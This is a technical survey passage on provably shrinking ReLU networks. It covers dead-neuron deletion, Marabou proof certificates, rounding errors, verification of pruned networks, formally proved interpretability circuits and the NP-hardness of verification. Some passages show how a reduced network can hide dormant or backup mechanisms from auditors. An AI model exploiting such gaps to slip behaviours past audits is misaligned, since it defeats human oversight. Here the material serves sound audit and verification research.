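Suppose a network has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), a second-layer neuron d = ReLU(h1 − 2.5) and the output y = h1 + 10d. For inputs between 0 and 1, h1 is at most 2, so d is always 0 and an engineer can delete it. Suppose fine-tuning then raises the weight of x1 in h1 from 1 to 2. At (1, 1), h1 becomes 3 and d becomes 0.5, so the network that still has d outputs 3 + 5 = 8. The reduced network outputs 3 after the same change to h1.

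Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output, and the weights into and out of a dead neuron have no effect. Fine-tuning on inputs from the domain therefore does not change d's weights at first, but it can revive d by changing an earlier layer.

Editing activations has the same effect. If an auditor sets h1 directly to 3 to see how the rest of the network responds, d switches on in the original network but is absent from the reduced one. Auditors need the original to study how a model might behave after more training or when its activations are edited.

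### What the auditor has to trust

Even a finding that should carry over depends on the proof, so the auditor has to trust that the domain contains the inputs that occur in use, that the verifier made no mistake, and that the deployed network's arithmetic is close enough to the proof's. The domain is the easiest to check, because a short program can test whether each incoming input lies within the stated ranges.

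Verifiers are large programs that can contain bugs, and most of them round numbers during long calculations. Proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, according to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024). Instead, a verifier can record its proof of each UNSAT answer in a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check.

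Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. Suppose the query asks for an input that takes y = h1 + 3h3 to 5 or more. Since h1 is always on, Marabou has to consider only the two states of h3:

- If h3 is off, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If h3 is on, y = 4x1 − 2x2, which is at most 4.

The certificate is a tree with one branch for each state. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the network's equations into a contradiction. In the second branch, the equations are y = h1 + 3h3, h1 = x1 + x2 and h3 = x1 − x2, and the multipliers are 1, 1 and 3. Adding the multiplied equations gives y = 4x1 − 2x2, which cannot reach 5. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

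The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that the branches cover both states of each neuron, and that each list of multipliers gives a contradiction. It doesn't need to search for anything. Larger certificates also contain intermediate steps, such as "if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its pre-activation is at most 5", and the checker compares each step with a fixed list of permitted rules.

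In tests on ACAS Xu, Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 queries, and the certificates had over 1.46 million branch ends. The checker rejected 77 of these branch ends, so only 97 of the 113 certificates passed in full. A more precise solver then confirmed each of the 77 contradictions in under 20 seconds, so the answers were right but parts of the recorded proofs were wrong. Producing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, but the team had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce them, so the full increase may be larger. The certificates also do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production.

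Marabou's 535 proofs of dead neurons in the NNSimplify experiment predate this work and have no certificates. An engineer who repeated the experiment now could supply a certificate for each deletion.

### Making certificates smaller and their checkers more reliable

Certificates can become too large to store. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marabou, with 16 GB of memory, ran out on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. On the queries that every version solved, the average certificate for an UNSAT answer contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers.

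Many intermediate steps are not needed for the final contradictions. The team's method traces each contradiction back to the steps it depends on and deletes the rest while the verifier is still running. This cut the average ACAS Xu certificate to about 59,000 lists and the average checking time from 66 to 9 seconds, but verification took 13% longer. The number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107. None of the 180 queries ran out of memory, although 29 reached the five-hour limit.

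A second procedure removes steps that make a contradiction stronger than it needs to be. In the second branch above, y is at most 4 but must be at least 5, so a step that tightened this limit by less than 1 would be unnecessary. With both procedures, the best version reduced average certificate size by 37% to 82% across six benchmark sets.

The checker also needs to be trustworthy. Marabou's original checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one that uses exact arithmetic, and formally proved that its central calculation is correct. It accepted all 90 test certificates from robot-navigation queries, but took about 106 seconds on average, versus 0.05 for the original. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the checker easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible. They have also proved that the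 case splits and permitted rules are sound, but have not yet combined these proofs into one for the whole checker.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a solver-independent format for exact certificates. The multipliers in these certificates are fractions, so a checker can add them without rounding. The paper also proves that a contradiction among linear constraints on d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which limits the size of each list of multipliers.

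### Certifying an abstract network

When a verifier works on an abstract network, the auditor needs both a certificate for the verifier's answer and evidence that the abstract network bounds the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two parts, a proof that the abstract network is safe and a proof that its outputs enclose the original's. The method builds on Ladner and Althoff's reduction, which replaces neurons with intervals.

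In the earlier example of that reduction, with x1 between 0.9 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.1, h3 contributes between 2.4 and 3 to the output. The engineer can remove h3 and use the abstract network h1 + b, where b may be any number between 2.4 and 3. To prove that the original never exceeds 4.2, she needs two things:

- A Marabou certificate that h1 + b never exceeds 4.2. Marabou can treat b as an extra input with its own range.
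- A record that lets the checker recalculate the interval for h3, multiply it by 3 and confirm that the result matches the range of b.

In a deeper network, the second part repeats this check for each layer. Because the checker receives both networks, it only has to confirm that each removal is valid, not decide which neurons to remove. It can confirm this with exact arithmetic.

Deleting a neuron that is always off is a special case, in which the interval is [0, 0] and the next layer's bias does not change. The same format could therefore certify some exact reductions. But the format relies on interval arithmetic, so neurons that only a full MILP or Marabou search can prove inactive would need separate certificates.

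The paper's example contains the kind of mistake such a checker should catch. The removed neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but the Marabou query allows a contribution between −0.05 and 0.45, which is the calculated range of the output itself. A proof based on that query would not apply to the original network.

Elboher and colleagues describe this 2025 proposal as work in progress and leave implementation and evaluation for later. They expect smaller networks to have smaller certificates. This is plausible because the method only removes neurons, but wide intervals could make Marabou split more cases and so enlarge the certificates again.

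### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A checker that uses exact arithmetic can confirm a proof about the ideal network, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so the proof may not hold for it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that, for this reason, none of the leading verifiers they know of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network.

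Exact reduction can change the rounding. In exact arithmetic h3 + h4 equals 3h3, but a computer may round the two calculations differently. The outputs of two provably equivalent networks may therefore differ in their last digits, and the networks may even assign the same input to different classes when two scores are almost tied. Similarly, a neuron whose pre-activation is proved to be only just below 0 may come out slightly positive when the network runs. A safer rule would be to delete a neuron only if the proved upper bound on its pre-activation is below 0 by more than the largest possible rounding error.

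For ordinary networks, the practical risk seems small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested three normally trained image classifiers with a verified tool that certifies robustness in exact arithmetic. Searches at the usual radii found no image that contradicted a certificate for a test image. But these searches cannot rule one out, and the tool does not check whether the rounding errors are small.

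Murray also gives a method that does account for rounding error. Let L be a limit on how fast the winning class's lead over another class can change as the input changes. The exact-arithmetic tool certifies an input if the lead is greater than L times the radius. The new method requires the lead to exceed that threshold by an allowance for the worst rounding error anywhere within the radius. It takes milliseconds per input and certified only slightly fewer inputs on all the tested models except the CIFAR-10 one, where extra high-precision measurements recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the underlying theory, but not the program that applies it.

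This method covers robustness, not equivalence, but an engineer could handle rounding in a reduction in much the same way. If she can bound the rounding error in both the original and the reduced network, she can treat an exact reduction as one whose error is at most the sum of the two bounds.

### Whether smaller networks are easier to verify

An auditor might accept these complications if the reduced network were much easier to verify. The most direct experiments used networks pruned by heuristics and then retrained, so none of them is equivalent to its original.

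*Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) compared removing neurons with removing individual weights. In each query, a verifier had ten minutes to find an input close to a given image that the network would misclassify, or to prove that there was none. The table shows how many queries each of the three verifiers settled for the smaller of two MNIST networks, out of 19 for Marabou and 20 for each of the others.

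| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 76% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Trained for sparsity, not pruned | 112 | 52,896 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The network with 27 neurons had almost twice as many weights as the one with 112, but it was easier to verify. Guidotti and colleagues explain that each ReLU adds variables and constraints to the problem, while removing a weight mostly saves arithmetic. When they ran ERAN without its exact search, so that it only calculated bounds, the 112-neuron network was faster to check, taking 0.23 seconds against 0.40 for the 27-neuron network.

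The last row is the most relevant to exact reduction. A training penalty pushed many of this network's neuron scaling factors towards 0, and nobody removed any neurons afterwards. MIPVerify and ERAN still verified it much more easily than the original, probably because their solvers discard any neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all 0. If so, deleting those neurons beforehand would have made little difference to verification.

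Shrinking a network did not always make it easier to verify. On the larger MNIST network, MIPVerify settled 17 queries for the version trained for sparsity but only 14 after neurons were removed. Moderate pruning of that network left nearly all queries unsolved. Accuracy also fell in the cases that were easiest to verify, from 98.2% to 95.1% for the 27-neuron network. Some sparse networks also caused numerical problems. Marabou sometimes returned UNSAT immediately, which the team suspected was an error and counted as a failure, and MIPVerify sometimes returned no valid numbers. An engineer who shrinks a network to make verification easier may therefore need certificates even more than before.

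A newer study with a stronger verifier found no steady improvement as pruning increased. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in satellite images of Mars. They removed 10% to 80% of the convolutional weights, smallest first, and retrained each network to a fixed accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to prove robustness within a given radius. The table gives the mean number of images proved robust out of 100, with the standard deviation across the ten networks.

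| Weights removed | MNIST, radius 0.007 | Mars frost, radius 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 62.1 ± 5.9 |
| 20% | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 62.9 ± 7.0 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 63.3 ± 5.3 |
| 60% | 44.2 ± 27.2 | 64.2 ± 5.8 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 65.3 ± 2.8 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 63.8 ± 5.7 |

On MNIST, the number fell, rose and then fell sharply as pruning increased. On the Mars images, it rose slightly up to 70% pruning, but at the largest radius tested, 0.0009, no pruned network did better on average than the unpruned ones. Le and Cao conclude that the best amount of pruning is 40% to 50% for MNIST and 70% to 80% for Mars frost. The evidence for an optimum on MNIST is weak, because the gain at 40% is only about five images and individual networks vary by far more than that, though the drop at 80% is much clearer.

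These counts also do not show whether pruning made the proofs easier or the networks more robust. An image may go unproved because the verifier ran out of time or because the network is not robust there, and retraining can change both. The study removed weights rather than whole neurons, so if Guidotti and colleagues' explanation is right, the pruning was unlikely to shorten the search much.

An exact reduction leaves robustness unchanged within the domain, so any gain has to come from easier proofs. That gain may be small, because a verifier needs no case split for a neuron it can quickly prove stable, even if no engineer has deleted it. Deletion should help more when stability is hard to prove, or when an auditor plans to run many queries, because the engineer then has to prove stability only once.

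## Whether smaller networks are easier for people to understand

An auditor who wants to know how a network reaches its decisions has fewer parts to read in a reduced network. Ideally none of them is idle, so she does not spend time studying a neuron that does nothing. In the running example, a reader of the original network has to notice that h2 is always off and that h4 is always twice h3. A reader of the reduced network, y = h1 + 3h3, can see much sooner that the output is x1 + x2 when x2 is at least x1, and 4x1 − 2x2 otherwise.

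The gain is smaller in trained networks, because exact reductions remove few neurons from most of them. Slicing leaves people with thousands of small networks to read instead of one, and an abstract network can be used to answer only one question.

Papers on provable reduction report the number of neurons removed, accuracy and running time, but not how well people understand the reduced network. Researchers could test this directly by planting a fault in a network, giving some auditors the original and others the reduced version, and counting how many in each group find the fault. None of the studies described here included that comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

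Some of the evidence comes from ordinary pruning. In 2019, Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, and used an automatic test to count the hidden units that respond to a concept people recognise. The count stayed the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights. By this measure, pruning up to that point made the network neither harder nor easier to read. But the test assesses units one at a time, and having fewer connections should help more when a reader tries to follow how the units work together.

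### Circuits that provably match the network near chosen inputs

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks rarely try to understand a whole network at once. They look for a circuit, a subset of components that accounts for one behaviour, and usually prefer the smallest they can find. They test a candidate by patching, which means fixing everything outside it to constants, such as 0 or average values, and checking that the output still matches that of the full network. The check normally covers only sample inputs, so, as with heuristic pruning, the match may not hold on other inputs.

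In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan replace this check with a proof. They use a verifier to compare the circuit with the full network, but only in small regions around chosen images. A result of UNSAT proves that the two outputs stay within a tolerance of each other throughout those regions. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and work backwards from the last layer, removing each component if the proof still succeeds without it.

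They compared this with a version that tests each removal only on the chosen images, usually three of the same class. In the convolutional networks, the components are filters, which are small sets of weights applied across the whole image. The table gives average sizes and times per circuit.

| Task | Components in the network | Tested circuit | Proved circuit | Tested circuits that held up | Time, tested | Time, proved |
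|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

None of the proved circuits failed, and they needed at most about three more components on average than the tested ones. (The paper reports 31 neurons in the MNIST network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.) The comparison favours the proofs somewhat, because the tested circuits were found without trying any altered images. Trying some at each step would probably have taken much less than ten minutes and prevented many of the failures, but it could not have ruled out the rest.

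Each of these circuits explains how the network treats only a few images and slightly altered versions of them. On MNIST, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When the team raised that limit to 0.05, the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so they offered little simplification. None of the tested circuits remained valid at the higher limit.

A circuit's size also depends on what it has to preserve. For the MNIST results in the table, the correct class's score only had to stay within 2 of the original. Another class's score could still rise, so the circuit might predict a different label. The proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons when the team instead required the correct class to keep half its lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 when all ten scores had to stay within 4. An auditor told that a 12-neuron circuit "explains" a decision should therefore ask which outputs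 it reproduces, and how closely.

A circuit may match the full network only because the components it leaves out are fixed at 0. A second, stricter guarantee requires the match to hold when those components take any combination of values that the network produces for some input in a stated region. The encoding gives the network and the circuit separate inputs and copies the values of the omitted components from the network to the circuit.

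On MNIST, circuits found with zeros averaged 20.0 neurons, and 58% passed the stricter test. Those found with mean values averaged 19.2 neurons, and 55.7% passed. The proved circuits averaged only 17.0 neurons, so the guarantee did not make them larger. But on CIFAR-10, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters.

A smaller circuit can be more faithful to the full network than a larger one. For one traffic sign, researchers mapped which parts of the image mattered most to the network and to two circuits. The map for a 26-filter circuit checked by proof was closer to the full network's map than the map for a 35-filter circuit checked by testing.

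### Four meanings of "smallest"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a network of six components. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. The output combines the components with XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The components are:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

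Any value XOR itself is 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2. A circuit is faithful if its components still give x2 for every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
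| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit v1, v2, v3 looks minimal when components are removed one at a time, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful. The circuit v2, v4 computes x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2, and removing any part of it would make it unfaithful. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the network combines both inputs and cancels x1, while a reader of v1 would conclude that it simply copies x2. Both circuits are faithful on every input, so a proof of faithfulness does not single out one explanation.

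Higher grades usually take more queries. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit, and the number of queries it needs grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Repeated passes through the components find a locally minimal circuit, but the number of queries can grow with the square of the network's size. A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This condition fails in the XOR example, where v1 is faithful but v1 and v2 together are not.

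Hadad and his coauthors prove that adding components is safe when a circuit has to meet both of their guarantees and the patching region covers the input region. Their proof also requires that any neuron values from one input can be combined with the other neurons' values from another input to give a state the network can reach. This requirement is strong, and the running example doesn't meet it, because h1 is 0 at (0, 0) and h3 is 1 at (1, 0), but no input gives both values.

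Under the same conditions, an engineer can also find the smallest circuit. She looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal always breaks the match. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so the smallest collection with a member from each is the smallest circuit. If she searches only for small blocking sets, she gets a lower limit on the circuit's size. In tests on 50 MNIST images with blocking sets of up to three components, some circuits from the single pass were the same size as this limit, so they were the smallest possible.

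A network smaller than the smallest exact circuit may still compute the same function, because a circuit can only leave components out, not merge them. In the running example, with missing neurons set to 0, the smallest exact circuit is h1, h3 and h4. Merging h4 into h3 preserves the function and leaves only two neurons.

### Using an abstract network to explain one decision

An auditor may care more about which parts of an input determined a decision than about the neurons. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a sufficient explanation, a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the predicted class however the other features vary within a stated radius.

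Suppose the running example has a second class with the score 2x2, the input is (1, 0), and each feature may change by up to 0.9 within the domain. If x1 stays at 1, the first score is at least 2.2 and the second is at most 1.8, so x1 alone is a sufficient explanation. Fixing x2 alone is also sufficient, because if it stays at 0, the first score is at least 0.4 and the second is 0. At least one feature must stay fixed, since the second class wins at (0.1, 0.9). The decision therefore has two minimal explanations, and the one an engineer finds depends on which feature she tries letting vary first.

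Testing whether a feature can be allowed to vary takes one verifier query, so an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, takes 784 queries. Bassan and colleagues run these queries on abstract networks built with Ladner and Althoff's method, which replaces neurons with ranges. If an explanation is sufficient for the abstract network, it is also sufficient for the original. If a query fails because the abstract network is too coarse, they refine that network.

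In the example with x1 fixed, replacing both h1 and h3 with their ranges gives a first score between 1.3 and 4.9. The query fails because the second score, 2x2, can reach 1.8. Restoring h1 makes the first score at least 1.3 + x2, which is greater than 2x2 for every allowed x2, so the query succeeds.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
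| Average time with abstraction | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit in a second test | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Features left at the limit, original network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Features left at the limit, with abstraction | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Both methods reach the same explanation if they run to the end, so abstraction makes explanations smaller only when a time limit stops the run early. Anchors and SIS, two popular sampling-based methods, gave explanations that were truly sufficient for at most 25% of images. Anchors took about a second or less per image.

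Explanations from coarse abstract networks contain more features because the ranges are wide, not because the original network depends on those features. It is therefore doubtful that watching an explanation shrink as the abstract network grows gives extra insight into the prediction, although Bassan and colleagues suggest it does. The method also builds a new small network for each query, so the auditor has no single one to study. An explanation with 204 pixels is still a lot to interpret, especially as it does not show how the network uses them.

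### Fewer connections instead of fewer neurons

The best evidence that a simpler network is easier to understand comes from models trained to be simple. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to 0. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

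They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

The team also chose three circuits that looked simple and read them by hand, which took a researcher roughly a day each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then outputs the matching mark.

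Isolating a circuit for a task makes it look simpler than it is in the full model. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. In a second circuit, which counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues expect that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

These results support the idea that simpler networks are easier to read, but the simplicity comes from having fewer connections per neuron. When the team widened the models and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, each neuron had fewer connections, and both performance and readability improved. Exact reduction can have the opposite effect, because a merged neuron takes on the outgoing connections of all the neurons it replaces, and folding can replace a few connections with many. An engineer who wants a readable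 network may therefore do better to keep some neurons that she could provably remove.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

This approach is of limited use to someone auditing an existing network. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other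 mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Unlike with an exact reduction, there is no proof that the sparse model matches the ordinary one.

### Testing whether an explanation is right

A convincing explanation of a small network may still be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Making a network smaller doesn't remove this problem, since a random network can be small too. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

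One way to test an explanation is to predict something new from it. According to Gao and colleagues, their bracket-counting circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and uses the result as the nesting depth. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit.

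Another test is whether the explanation shortens a proof. A proof about the running example's output that uses no facts about the network's structure may have to consider 16 combinations of neuron states, because each of the four hidden neurons can be on or off. Knowing that h1 is always on and h2 is always off reduces the 16 combinations to four, and also knowing that h4 is twice h3 reduces them to two.

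In 2024, Gross and colleagues applied this idea to small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained to output the largest of a few numbers. Running such a model on every possible input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. The team wrote 102 strategies for computer-assisted proofs and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds on accuracy. The main difficulty was small errors with no clear pattern. In a short proof, one has to add these up as if each took its worst value. Lahav and Katz's error bounds for ACAS Xu grew for the same reason.

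Wu and colleagues (2025) used the test on networks that earlier researchers had tried to explain. These networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways to reorder five objects. Their new explanation let them prove at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. They could not get a useful bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone, which suggests that those explanations were incomplete.

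Proof length measures whether someone has found structure in a network that shortens the proof, but most people mean more than that by understanding. For example, a short proof of a network's accuracy may not help an auditor who wants to know why the network fails on a particular input.

### What deletion and merging can hide

People often worry that small networks may pack several functions into each neuron. Researchers call it superposition when a network overlaps concepts to represent more of them than it has neurons. This is a risk when an engineer trains a smaller network or retrains a pruned one, because training can give any neuron a new function. Exact deletion and merging cannot give the remaining neurons new functions, because those neurons keep their values, but they also cannot separate functions that a neuron already mixes.

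Approximate merging is riskier. To simplify the bracket-counting circuit, Gao and colleagues merged the outputs of two attention layers that sent nearly the same signal to one channel. They checked this by replacing the later layer's output with a linear function of the earlier one's. The model's prediction error rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the later output entirely, so the replacement recovered most of that output's effect. They consider this merge harmless, but warn that merging nodes that seem redundant can hide superposition.

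Even an exact reduction can hide a backup mechanism. Suppose a network outputs h3 + c, where c = ReLU(x1 − x2 − h3). While h3 works normally, c is always 0, so an engineer can prove that c is stably inactive and delete it. For the input (1, 0), both versions output 1. Disabling h3 raises c to 1 in the original network, so its output stays at 1, but the reduced network's output falls to 0. An auditor who studied only the reduced network would wrongly conclude that disabling h3 stops the behaviour, which is a serious mistake if the behaviour is harmful.

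### Whether neurons are the right thing to count

All these reductions aim for fewer neurons, which helps people understand a network only if individual neurons have a clear meaning. Many researchers have doubted that they do since finding single neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. These researchers turned to features, which are patterns across many neurons that a second trained model identifies. On that view, the number of neurons gives little indication of how many concepts an auditor has to understand.

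Some recent work suggests that individual neurons can be understood. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job.

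*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still do different jobs at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and texts about the Gospel writer.

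They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so each of these neurons may look redundant when tested alone.

If Cammarata is right, having fewer neurons does not make a network clearer. Cammarata trained versions of one image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated things. A smaller network is therefore quicker to read but gives less detail, which could matter to an auditor looking for a fault that affects only one kind of car. However, these networks were trained at different sizes, whereas an exact reduction shrinks a network that is already trained and does not change how specific the remaining neurons are.

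An auditor may also be able to ignore most neurons without removing them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Different neurons matter for different tokens, so few are redundant over a whole domain, but an auditor studying one decision could start with the neurons that have the strongest activations.

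In large models, even this smaller share is too many neurons for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

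At that scale, AI systems would have to examine most of the neurons. Tigges and colleagues already use AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. In a test against random text, another model used these descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. When AI systems do the examining, extra neurons mainly add to computing costs, so removing a few per cent of the neurons would make little difference.

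Removing neurons could hinder some audits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the model before fine-tuning, which helps an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning has hidden. This requires both models to have matching neurons. If an engineer shrinks the two models separately, she may remove different neurons from each, including some that the fine-tuning changed.

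## How large a network the proofs can reach

The largest network that Serra and colleagues reduced exactly had 1,600 hidden neurons, while many language models have billions of weights. Faster verifiers could close some of this gap. But the problem is hard in the worst case no matter how fast the computer is, and the transformers behind language models seem to have little exact redundancy.

### Why the worst case is hard

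Katz and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. The claim was right, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

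One gap was that Katz and colleagues proposed an input that satisfies the query as evidence, but did not show that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on or off state of each ReLU as evidence. Once these states are fixed, every neuron is either 0 or a weighted sum, so finding a suitable input means solving a linear program, which a computer can do quickly. It follows that a suitable input with a short description also exists.

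The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, the task is to find true or false values for some variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". A network can turn this into a question about whether one neuron is dead. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and build the first hidden layer as follows:

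- For each clause, add a neuron that is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2).
- For each variable x, add the neurons ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(½ − x). Subtracting both from ½ gives the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

Let T be the sum of all the clause neurons and all these distances, and put the neuron d = ReLU(½ − T) in the second hidden layer. If some true-or-false setting satisfies every clause, T is 0 at that setting and d is ½. Now suppose no setting does. Rounding any input to the nearest true-or-false setting then gives one that breaks some clause, so that clause's neuron is 1 there. Moving back to the original input lowers the neuron's value by at most the distance moved, and T includes that distance, so T is at least 1 at every input and d is always 0. So d is dead exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

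Proving a neuron dead is therefore coNP-complete. Short evidence always exists for "not dead" but probably not for "dead", where the certificate may be enormous. This is why refuting stability is easier than proving it. Serra and colleagues note that any input to the network gives a valid solution to its MILP encoding, whereas finding a valid solution to an MILP is NP-hard in general.

Finding the smallest equivalent network is at least as hard. Suppose d is the network's only output. If the puzzle has no solution, d is always 0 and the smallest network has no hidden neurons. If the puzzle has a solution, d is never negative, and it equals ½ at the solution and 0 at the centre of the domain. No linear function behaves like this, so the network needs at least one hidden neuron. Even learning whether the smallest network has any hidden neurons would therefore solve the puzzle. The problem remains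 hard when small changes to the weights are allowed, because deciding whether such changes would make a network compressible is NP-complete even for simple tanh networks.

Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases can take only three values. But an engineer can easily find the maximum of a neuron in the first hidden layer by setting each input with a positive weight to its upper limit and each with a negative weight to its lower limit. Verification also takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit as the rest of the network grows.

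Worst-case results are also weak evidence about typical networks. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, in much the same way as the construction above. According to Ladner and colleagues, four verifiers solved all 100, with time limits that averaged about 100 seconds.

### Up to 2ⁿ cases

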